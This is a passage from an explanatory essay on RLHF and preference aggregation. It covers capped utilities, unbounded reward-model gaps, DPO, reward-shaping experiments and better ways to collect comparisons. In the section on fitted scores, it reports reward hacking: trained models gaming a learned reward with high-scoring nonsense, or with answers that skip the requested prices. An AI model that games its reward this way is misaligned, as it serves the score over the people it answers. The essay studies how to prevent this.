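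This version also guarantees that if x wins at least half its comparisons with y, the capped leads of everyone who prefers y add up to at most 2.07 times the capped leads of everyone who prefers x. This follows because a person's chance of picking the option they prefer exceeds ½ by between 0.1205 and 0.25 times the capped lead in scaled units. The lower limit comes from the chord and the upper limit from the tangent. Similarly, switching from a maximal lottery to any alternative can't bring capped gains of more than 2.07 times the capped losses.

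In the population with β = 10, switching from one of the other options to option a gives a's supporters a capped gain of 0.4 each. Averaged over the population, that gain is 0.0190, which is again twice the majority's average loss of 0.0095.

The drawback is that capped leads don't add up. If three options have scaled utilities of 0, 4 and 8, each leads the one below it by 4, but the best also leads the worst by only 4. When people disagree, this can produce a cycle. Suppose the population consists of three equal groups with these scaled utilities:

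| Group | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The options tie, each with a full average of 4. With capped leads, two groups prefer x to y by 4 and the other prefers y to x by 4, so x has an average lead of 4/3 over y. Likewise, y leads z by 4/3 and z leads x by 4/3. No option is best, so we can't divide the best option's average by the average of the option a method chose. We can only ask whether switching to some alternative would bring much larger gains than losses.

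Capping differences doesn't help people with needs above the cap either. In the caption example, a viewer's capped lead is 0.4 whether captions are worth 1 or 100 to them.

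## The view that the learned reward should be bounded during training

Some AI researchers bound the scores that a reward model gives to answers while they train a language model on those scores. They do this because RLHF trains the language model to produce the answers with the highest scores, and a very high score is often a mistake. This bound differs from a cap on utility, which changes how we judge a finished system. Someone who counts every utility in full can accept the bound, because it limits uncertain estimates rather than the benefits people receive.

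### Why fitted scores keep growing

Developers fit a reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(d) over all comparisons, where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The slope of this loss has size 1 − σ(d), which determines how strongly each training step pushes the two scores apart.

| Gap d | Loss | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.0181 | 0.0180 |
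| 6 | 0.00248 | 0.00247 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.0000454 |

The loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows but never reaches zero, so if one answer in a pair wins every comparison, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The slope of the loss flattens as the gap grows, so training widens the gap more and more slowly, and its final size depends on when the developer stops. If the gap starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the slope, it reaches 4.6 after 100 units of training time, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000.

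Unanimous pairs are common, because a pair with only one judgment is always unanimous. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out that preference data often contain only one judgment per pair, or at most a few, while the models fit to them can have billions of parameters. A neural network can't set every gap independently, and developers usually stop training early. Both slow the growth of the gaps, but neither provides information about how large a gap should be.

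The fading slope also leaves mistakes uncorrected. If the true gap is 6 and the reward model estimates 10, the average loss rises by only 0.0075 per comparison. If two answers are equally good and the model estimates a gap of 4, the error is the same size, but the average loss rises by 1.3, almost 180 times as much.

The next stage of RLHF magnifies such errors. At its optimum, this stage multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 1, a score that is 4 too high makes an answer about 55 times too likely relative to the others.

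Researchers call the result reward hacking, where the learned score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give two examples from their training runs in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. A model asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace produced high-scoring nonsense about "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Another model, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

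### Infinite rewards in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the exp(r/λ) formula in reverse. If a language model were the optimum of RLHF for some reward, that reward would be

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt,

where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the starting model's. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, so an answer's reward rises when the model becomes more likely to give it.

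Fisch and colleagues prove that these implicit rewards tend towards infinity when each answer appears in only one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each answer. Whatever the value of λ, the loss is smallest when every winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by an infinite amount, so changing λ can slow training but can't change where it ends up. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the penalty balances any finite reward.

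The loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's, so the winner can become rarer too. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers 1% of the time and λ = 0.1.

| Probability of the winner | Probability of the loser | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.693 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.659 |
| 0.1% | One in a billion | 0.224 |

The model in the last row fits the comparison best, although it gives the preferred answer only a tenth as often as the starting model did. It now gives other answers almost all the time. Fisch and colleagues prove that some of the models with the lowest loss almost always give answers that are not in the data.

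Their remedy is to bring back a separate reward model, whose scores developers can keep finite, and train the language model to match the differences between those scores. A cautious version, which allows for several plausible reward models, performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

Another remedy is to change the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, which is smallest at a finite gap and increases as the gap moves away from that value in either direction. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* derives a performance guarantee that depends on the curvature of the loss. A squared loss has constant curvature, whereas the curvature of the logistic loss is p(1 − p), which approaches zero at large gaps. This is the same quantity that measures the information in a comparison. In the paper's summarization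 experiment, IPO outperformed DPO.

### Three ways to bound a score

Developers can also leave the fitted reward model alone and transform its scores before they train the language model. Three common transformations are:

- **Hard clipping:** min(r, c), which replaces every score above a ceiling c with c.
- **A sigmoid relative to a reference answer:** σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score.
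- **The log-sigmoid of the centred reward:** log σ(r − r_ref).

The table applies them to scores of 1, 4 and 10.

| Transformation | Score 1 | Score 4 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Clipping at 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Sigmoid, reference at 0 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.99995 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at 0 | −0.313 | −0.018 | −0.00005 |
| Sigmoid, reference at 4 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
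| Log-sigmoid, reference at 4 | −3.05 | −0.69 | −0.002 |

Clipping keeps the full difference between scores of 1 and 4 but treats all scores above 5 alike. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid keep different scores distinct, but with the reference at 0, raising a score from 4 to 10 adds less than 0.02 to the reward. These two differ mainly for poor answers. An answer scoring 10 below the reference gets 0.00005 from the sigmoid and −10 from the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so it rewards improvements to very bad answers almost in full.

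Centring matters because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, and shifting it could push several answers above a ceiling of 5. Subtracting the reference answer's score cancels any such shift.

The sigmoid of the centred score is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an answer beats the reference. Training on it therefore favours a high predicted win rate against the reference, so this approach is close to the view that win rates should replace utilities. With the log-sigmoid, training uses the average logarithm of the same probability.

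Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from a definition of the goal. Call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference answer. The aim is a model that behaves like the starting model restricted to its good answers. By Bayes' rule, such a model gives each answer with probability proportional to

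π₀(y) × P(y is good).

The optimum of RLHF is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r/λ), where π₀ is the base policy and λ is the weight on the KL penalty. If we replace r with log P(y is good) and set λ = 1, the optimum is π₀ conditioned on y being good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log P(y is good) is log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of a reference response. A different λ raises the probability of being good to the power 1/λ.

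Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers, one that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores with λ = 1 makes the second answer 10 times more likely relative to the first. Training on the transformed scores reduces that factor to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. They argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't reliably rank them.

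A bound on the score does not by itself keep the language model near its starting point, because the penalty's weight also matters. At the weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main experiments, a model trained to the optimum on the sigmoid would still favour the second answer by a factor of 6, and one trained to the optimum on raw scores would favour it by a factor of about 10^200. Real training stops long before either optimum, but a factor this large shows how much depends on scores that the data barely constrain.

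The log-sigmoid also changes how developers combine several qualities. Suppose one answer beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The sums of their raw scores are about equal, because the second answer's high harmlessness score offsets its low helpfulness score. If the two judgments are independent, the first answer beats the references on both qualities with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.45. Adding the log-sigmoids gives the logarithms of these probabilities, so training favours the first answer.

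Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on comparisons that Anthropic collected. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. When they trained for both qualities at once, the transformation improved results whether the language model stayed close to its starting point or moved far from it. Without the transformation, performance got worse as the model moved farther away.

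### The reward-shaping experiments

Fu and colleagues compared these transformations with other remedies on two small language models (Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B), using the UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF comparison datasets. Their most detailed results come from Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model picked the preferred answer in roughly 70% of test pairs. They trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

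With raw scores, the win rate rose and then fell while the scores kept climbing. Fixed ceilings such as min(r, 5) reduced the problem, and lower ceilings reduced it more. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped, but the sigmoid gave a higher win rate at similar scores.

Some bounds did not prevent reward hacking. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean failed, probably because the mean rises with the language model's scores and raises the ceiling. The log-sigmoid also failed, in contrast to Wang and colleagues' results. With both methods, as with raw scores, reward hacking began when the average score reached about 6. Penalising large scores while fitting the reward model did not help either.

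Three methods avoided reward hacking during one pass through the data: the sigmoid, rescaling scores between their running minimum and maximum, and averaging the weights of five reward models. The sigmoid had the highest win rate at the end. In a second pass, the win rates of the other two fell while the sigmoid's stayed high. It also led by at least five percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat a baseline's.

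Fu and colleagues conclude that the shaped reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Early in training, the model's answers score about the same as the reference, so the centred score is near zero, where the sigmoid has its steepest slope of 0.25. They also tested the opposite shape, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the centred score. Its slope at zero is only 0.00037, and it flattens abruptly just above 3. This curve led to lower win rates at the start and reward hacking later. A sigmoid without centring also did much worse than the centred one. Using a single reference answer worked about as well as using ten.

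They give two reasons why a bound helps. One is that it steadies the training of the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. Very large rewards vary more, which makes them harder to predict and leads to erratic updates. A reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. This benefit would remain even if every high score were correct.

The other reason to bound the reward is that high scores are unreliable. The predicted probability of beating the reference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, but predicted it poorly above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of only 1.4, so the reward model's errors appear well before the gaps of 4 or more at which saturation makes human comparisons uninformative. The sigmoid limits how much the language model can gain in this unreliable range, though moving from 0.8 to 1 still earns a fifth of the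 total reward.

A second set of experiments gives a more mixed picture. Fu and colleagues trained four models on about 43,000 examples from HH-RLHF, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, raw scores eventually reduced Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, and Llama3.1-8B collapsed as well. The sigmoid prevented both collapses. On Qwen3-4B, however, neither method collapsed and the sigmoid made little difference. They also tried two other training algorithms: A2C, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. The results include these approximate final win rates:

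| Model and algorithm | Raw scores | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, A2C | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Llama3.1-8B, GRPO | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Two of the researchers also compared 200 of the sigmoid-trained model's answers with the starting model's. One preferred the sigmoid-trained model's answer in 70% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

GRPO probably weakens the effect of a bound because it rescales the rewards, subtracting the mean for a group of answers to the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. If a group contains two answers, scoring 4 and 10, the rescaled rewards are the same with or without the sigmoid, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the sigmoid's reduction of the gap. But in a group scoring 1, 4 and 10, the sigmoid reduces the rescaled lead of the best answer over the second from 1.6 to 0.15.

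DPO did better than training with either kind of reward in several of these experiments. On Llama3.1-8B it reached a win rate of about 0.74, compared with 0.62 for GRPO with the sigmoid. DPO's implicit rewards can grow without limit in theory, but here training stopped after at most one pass through the data. The experiments cover only dialogue. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid has a limited effect on the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit is that performance drops less when training continues too long.

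### Clipped rewards and a population that disagrees

The experiments compare each model with its starting point but don't show how well the trained model serves people with different preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for RLHF with reward clipping. Brodkey and colleagues describe this method as truncating the fitted scores before training the language model on them.

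The result depends on how much the answers in the comparison data differ from the starting model's answers. Let B be an upper bound on the log ratio of an answer's probability in the data to its probability under the starting model. For a representative range of penalty weights, Oko and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the log ratio is zero, but the distortion is still of order β.

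B is a logarithm, so it grows slowly. An answer a thousand times as common in the data as in the starting model's output has a log ratio of 6.9, and one a million times as common has a log ratio of 13.8. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* accordingly calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Oko and colleagues attribute the exponential distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved possible for RLHF to such a mismatch.

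The earlier example with answers a, c and d shows how clipping can help. There RLHF favoured d over a and lost a factor of about 100, because the fitted scores relative to c approach −7.4 for a and −6.9 for d. If we raise every score below −5 to −5, a and d tie, RLHF keeps the starting model's even split between them, and the loss is only a factor of about 2. The benefit depends on where the floor is set, since a floor of −8 would change neither score.

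When the distributions match, no method can guarantee better than order β with one comparison per person. Brodkey and colleagues note that clipped RLHF matches a maximal lottery's guarantee only up to a constant, so its bound could be several times higher. The analysis also assumes infinitely many comparisons. With a finite β, every answer then loses some of the time, so the fitted scores would stay finite even without clipping. The theorem is therefore about the effects of disagreement and provides little information about the unlimited growth that small samples cause.

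### The incentive to improve good answers

One objection is that a bound removes the reason to improve answers that are already good. The sigmoid is nearly flat well above the reference, and the reward doesn't rise at all above a hard ceiling.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this objection a theoretical basis in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, where they prove that RLHF's objective is hard to optimise if the rewards of the language model's answers vary little, however accurately the reward model ranks them. For example, if half of a model's answers score 9 and the other half score 11, the scores have a standard deviation of 1. A sigmoid centred at 0 reduces this to about 0.00005, so training would hardly favour the better answers.

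Wang and colleagues consider diminishing returns an advantage. When trained on raw scores, a model can gain as much reward by making an excellent answer slightly more certain to win as by repairing a bad one, and it may not improve at all on some prompts. Flattening the top of the reward scale directs training towards the prompts where the model does badly. This reply is convincing if answers above the reference are about equally useful, but weaker if a few of them are worth far more to the people who receive them. Under a sigmoid centred at 0, the steady model from the earlier example would earn 0.98 and the erratic one only 0.70, even if the reward model scored all their answers correctly.

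The case for the bound therefore depends mostly on whether high scores are correct. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, scores were unreliable above a predicted win probability of 0.8, and removing the incentive to raise them further did little harm. The sigmoid ended three points behind raw scores on Qwen3-4B, where raw scores caused no collapse, and well ahead on models where raw scores did cause collapse. With a more accurate reward model, the bound would do more harm, because more of the improvement it discourages would be real.

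Developers can also restore the incentive by choosing a better reference. If the answers score 9 and 11 and the reference is at 10, the sigmoid gives them 0.27 and 0.73, and the standard deviation rises to 0.23. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good, that the model can achieve, and near which the reward model's predictions are meaningful. The last condition limits how high the reference can go. If people compared only answers that score near 0, the reward model is extrapolating when it scores answers at 9 and 11, and raising the reference to 10 would train the language model on that difference where the sigmoid is steepest.

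## The view that the missing information should be collected

Win rates, caps and bounded rewards all work with the comparisons already recorded. The remaining response is to ask different questions. Asking whether an excellent option beats an ordinary one teaches us little because we can already predict the answer. On this view, saturation results from the choice of questions, and asking ones with less predictable answers would fix it.

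### Intermediate options

Suppose option B has a scaled utility of 10 and an ordinary option has 0. Measuring the gap directly with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 comparisons. If the judge can also compare options with utilities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, we can measure five gaps of 2 and add them up. The better option wins each of these comparisons only 88% of the time, so losses are common.

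If we split N comparisons equally among k gaps, each estimated gap has variance k/(N·p(1 − p)). The errors are independent, so the variances add, and the standard error of the total is

k/√(N·p(1 − p)).

With k = 5 and p(1 − p) = 0.105, a standard error of 0.5 requires N = 4 × 25/0.105, or about 950 comparisons.

| Number of steps | Size of each step | Comparisons needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 88,000 |
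| 2 | 5 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 910 |
| 5 | 2 | 950 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 160,000 |

Tiny steps are wasteful because the errors of many estimates accumulate. The best step size is about 2.4. With steps near that size, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the total gap instead of exponentially. Measuring a gap of 20 this way takes about 3,700 comparisons, while measuring it directly takes nearly 2 billion.

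Careless answers also distort the chain's estimate less. Suppose the judge answers 2% of questions at random. B then wins 99.0% of direct comparisons with the ordinary option, and the estimated gap is 4.6 however many comparisons we collect. Adding up the estimated gaps for the five steps gives 9.6.

Like the earlier route through option A, the chain requires intermediate options and utility gaps that add up. It also requires β to be the same at every step. The exact shape of the curve matters less, because if every step has the same win rate, the total gap is five times the gap at one step under any model in which the win probability depends only on the difference in utility. Assuming that intermediate options exist is a stronger assumption, since one option may be far better than anything else available.

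### Choosing pairs before the utilities are known

Choosing steps of 2.4 would require knowing the utilities we are trying to measure. But a crude design that compares all 15 pairs of the six options equally often still does well. It needs about 1,700 comparisons, so having the intermediate options matters more than choosing the pairs perfectly.

An adaptive method does better by using earlier answers to choose the next pair. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested several such methods on simulated data. Their application is school assessment, where teachers judge which of two essays is better. At low and moderate noise, a rule based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a comparison's outcome is, produced the best rankings. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to separate the estimated scores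 did better. Their proof that the estimates converge requires the method to keep comparing every pair some of the time, so they mix in random pairs.

At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses hardly affected the rankings, but it would badly distort the sizes of the gaps. A judge who answers 30% of questions at random picks the better option at most 85% of the time. Given enough data, an analyst who didn't account for the random answers would therefore never find a gap above log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7. Jayasinghe and colleagues also repeat Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing can inflate the usual measure of the scores' reliability.

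Compared options can be too close together as well as too far apart. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace the accuracy of a learned ranking to two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference between two options' scores, and a large margin leaves room for error before their order flips. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs distinguish candidate score functions. It is low if two functions give the options very different scores but give the compared pairs nearly the same score differences.

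They trained small neural networks on simulated comparisons of 16 items and varied how often high-scoring items appeared as losing opponents. Very easy and very hard opponents both gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing opponents to raise connectivity improved accuracy when they stretched the scores so that margins were large, but didn't help when margins were tiny. Their method of choosing opponents uses the true scores, which a real developer doesn't have.

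Theoretical sample sizes show the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), all earlier sample-size bounds for RLHF methods that explore new answers grew exponentially with R_max, the range of the reward. Some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable, since a comparison across a gap of R_max carries only about e^(−R_max) information. The paper disproves this with an algorithm that avoids the exponential growth. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies the narrower task of finding the best k options and assumes a known limit on the size of every utility. Neither task requires measuring every large gap, so a method that succeeds at them may still estimate poorly how much better the best option is.

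### Asking the same person again

When people disagree, one answer per person can leave the order of average utilities undetermined, no matter which pairs are compared. Aiyer and Shao study the case where each person compares the same two options n times. They assume independent answers, a known β and utilities between 0 and 1.

The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference, limit the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average over people. Aiyer and Shao show that the limit biases the average. Suppose β = 1 and someone's true difference is 1. About half the time, chance produces an estimate above 1, which is reduced to 1, while estimates below 1 stay as they are, so the average is too low. With n comparisons per person, the typical error is 2.26/√n, and removing the upward errors lowers the average by about 0.9/√n. Adding more people doesn't help, because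 each person's estimate has the same bias.

In one of their simulated populations, about 34% of people prefer model X to model Y by 1, and the other 66% prefer Y by 0.49. X has the higher average utility by 0.015, although it wins only 49.9% of single comparisons. The limit lowers the estimates for X's supporters, which reduces X's average lead by about 0.34 × 0.9/√n. X stays ahead only if this reduction is less than 0.015, so n must exceed about 410. Aiyer and Shao tested a fixed list of values and found that 384 repetitions were too few and 512 were enough. In general, if Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models, keeping a bias of order 1/√n below Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions.

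Their remedy is to use the harmonic-number estimate from the discussion of caps, H(W) − H(n − W), and divide it by β. It works because the log-odds equal an infinite sum:

log(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

Here p^k is the probability of winning k comparisons in a row. With n comparisons we can estimate each power up to p^n without bias, and the harmonic formula combines these estimates. Its average is exactly the first n terms of the sum. For someone with β = 1 and a true difference of 1, the two methods give these averages:

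| Repetitions | Estimate limited to 1 | Harmonic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.77 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.000 |

The missing terms shrink exponentially as n grows, so about log(1/Δ) repetitions are enough, up to a constant that depends on β.

No method can improve on this logarithm. A record with W wins has probability p^W(1 − p)^(n − W), a polynomial in p of degree n. Two populations therefore produce the same records if the first n moments of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n) are equal. The log-odds are not a polynomial, so the average utilities can still differ, and Aiyer and Shao construct two such populations in which the models' order is reversed. The largest difference that can remain hidden shrinks exponentially with n but never reaches zero.

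A randomized version reduces the average number of questions to a constant. Each person answers the question K times, where K is a random number that is usually small. The first K terms of the sum are then estimated, and each is given extra weight to make up for the times when K is too small to include it. The average over many people stays the same, but the individual estimates are noisier.

### The Arena experiments

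Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on populations based on 140,000 votes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each group and constructed utilities from the scores of five language models. They set the smallest average gap to 0.005 and β to 1.

With the real mix of prompts, the harmonic, randomized and limited estimates all ranked the models correctly from one comparison per person, given enough people. The researchers then made the problem as hard as possible by multiplying or dividing each group's share of the mix by up to five. On this mix, the limited estimate needed 96 repetitions, the harmonic estimate needed four, and the randomized estimate needed 1.84 on average and at most four. A corrected version of the limited estimate, which replaces each possible value with a less biased one, needed 16.

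They also fixed the maximum at 32 repetitions in the hard version and counted how often each method ranked all five models correctly:

| Method | 100,000 people | 1 million people | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to the allowed range | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrected limited estimate | 14% | 83% | 100% |
| Harmonic | 60% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Randomized | 9% | 64% | 99.98% |

(Each "person" is one person with one task.) The limited estimate gets worse with more people because it converges on the wrong ranking.

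These experiments provide little evidence about very large utilities. With β = 1 and utilities between 0 and 1, no scaled gap exceeds 1 and no option wins more than 73% of the time. The required number of repetitions grows quickly with β. For Δ = 0.001, Aiyer and Shao's lower bound rises from 3 repetitions at β = 1 to 73 at β = 10, and the harmonic estimate requires far more. For a scaled gap of 10, the harmonic estimate still averages 7.4 after 1,000 comparisons.

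Combining repetition with intermediate options would help. If a person compares each of the five steps 20 times, the harmonic estimates add up to 9.9 on average, while spending the same 100 comparisons directly on the two end options gives 5.2. However, each person would need suitable intermediate options, and an option that lies between two others for one person may not for another.

### Two questions, or three options

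Asking each person the same question twice is enough to distinguish the two explanations of the InstructGPT contractors' disagreement. The covariance between two answers from the same person equals the variance, across people, of the probability of picking an option. It is zero if everyone picks the better answer with probability 0.84, and 0.13 if 84% of people always pick one answer and the rest always pick the other. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) use this covariance to measure lasting disagreement. They add that finding out how many people have no real preference requires letting people abstain, because repeating questions is not enough.

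*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* assumes that an option's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness, and that only the weights vary between people. If analysts can ask about any trade-off between features, one comparison per person identifies the average weights, and two different comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the paper also assumes that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude. That rules out the most troublesome case, a minority who care 100 times as much as everyone else.

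Researchers can instead ask people to pick the best of three options. Suppose A and B are nearly identical films, C is very different, and each wins half its pairwise contests. If people's opinions of C are unrelated to their opinions of A and B, then C is the favourite of about half of them. If opinions of all three films were unrelated, each would be the favourite of a third. The pairwise answers are the same in both cases. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise answers can't reveal such correlations when utilities follow a joint normal distribution across people. In that model, the win rate depends only on the average difference in utility divided by the spread of that difference, so a large average lead with much disagreement can produce the same win rate as a small lead with little disagreement.

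Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three answers identify essentially everything under suitable conditions, though the overall unit remains arbitrary. Assuming a normal distribution excludes skewed populations, where a few people care enormously. Best-of-three questions don't prevent saturation, since an option that almost always beats two opponents separately will almost always beat them together.

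### Asking how strong a preference is

A more direct approach is to ask people whether their preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that, for almost any fixed threshold between the two, one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of weights. The result again requires everyone's weights to have the same overall length. It also requires everyone to mean the same thing by "strong", and the analyst must control both the size and direction of the difference between the options.

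People can also say whether they prefer B to A more strongly than they prefer D to C. If the answers are accurate and there are enough options, these judgments determine utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. For example, if someone prefers M to an ordinary option exactly as strongly as they prefer B to M, then M's utility is halfway between the other two. Repeating this locates options at quarters and eighths of the distance. The method needs intermediate options, as a chain of opponents does, and it doesn't put different people's utilities in a common unit.

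In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used such judgments to train language models. Their version of DPO makes the reward gap larger for the stronger preference than for the weaker one. In a test with 5,000 comparisons, GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger. A separate reward model scored the resulting model's answers higher than those of ordinary DPO 62% of the time, compared with 57% for a version of DPO that used numerical scores. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers was better barely changed, at 63.0% compared with 62.8%.

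No people made these strength judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would make them. GPT-4.1's judgments matched the order implied by the numerical scores about 75% of the time, but other language models had assigned those scores. Even with better information about strength, Chittepu and colleagues had to limit the gap for the weaker preference to a fixed maximum, because unlimited gaps made training unstable.

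### Timing the answer

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times may contain information that choices lack. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy impressions of two options until the total favours one of them by b. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed v, equal to the difference in utility. The person picks the better option with probability σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

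The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), or about b/v for strong preferences, so it falls in inverse proportion to the gap, while the chance that the better option loses falls exponentially. If a choice between equal options takes 10 seconds on average, a choice with a scaled gap of 6 takes 3.3 seconds, a gap of 10 takes 2.0 and a gap of 20 takes 1.0. With twenty timed comparisons at a gap of 6 and twenty at a gap of 10, the difference in average response time would be nearly three times its standard error. In 100 untimed comparisons at each gap, the better option would usually win every one.

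*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that when preferences are strong, response times add information about how strong they are. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a training method that keeps small errors in the model of response times from biasing the learned reward.

Response times can even recover average utility from one anonymous answer per person. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) derive a weight for each response time. Multiplying the weight by +1 or −1, depending on the choice, gives an estimate whose average is exactly v. This holds for every person, so the average over people is the average difference in utility. If utilities also depend linearly on known features, the distortion falls to 1 as data accumulate.

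The result requires everyone to have the same b, though analysts can estimate it from the fastest responses. This is the usual assumption of a common β, and it again provides the common unit between people. Someone who answers quickly out of impatience would seem to care more than they do. Reading time causes a similar problem. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for time not spent deciding, but a few seconds of deciding could be hard to isolate when the answers take minutes to read.

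The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, to see whether it could recover people's average trade-off between money and delay. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate's cosine similarity to the target (where 1 means the same direction) was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement was consistent but small, partly because the Bradley–Terry fit was already close. The researchers also computed the target from people's choices, so the test did not independently check how strong their preferences were.

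### Choosing between gambles

A gamble can serve as an intermediate option when no real one exists. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between C for certain and a gamble on B, we know that C has a scaled utility of 2 but don't know B's. We can vary the chance of B until the judge picks each side half the time. If the judge maximizes expected utility, this happens at 20%, so B's scaled utility is 2/0.2 = 10.

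If the Bradley–Terry model applies to differences in expected utility, a choice near this point carries information of 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.01 about B's utility. Once we know roughly which chance to offer, we need about 400 choices to reach a standard error of 0.5. For larger utilities, we only need to offer smaller chances. If a deaf viewer values captions at 100 and another feature at 1, a 1% chance of captions is worth as much to them as the other feature for certain. If the scaled utility of the other feature is known, the same 400 choices would measure the value of captions to within about 5%.

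Choices between gambles can give the ratio of two utilities even if the option that almost always wins a direct comparison never loses one in the data. This method assumes that people understand small probabilities and weigh them correctly, which is doubtful when the chance is one in a thousand. It also assumes that the same utility is behind both choices between gambles and ordinary comparisons, which some dispute. Gambles don't provide a common unit for comparing utilities between people.

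### Cost, noise and occasional voters

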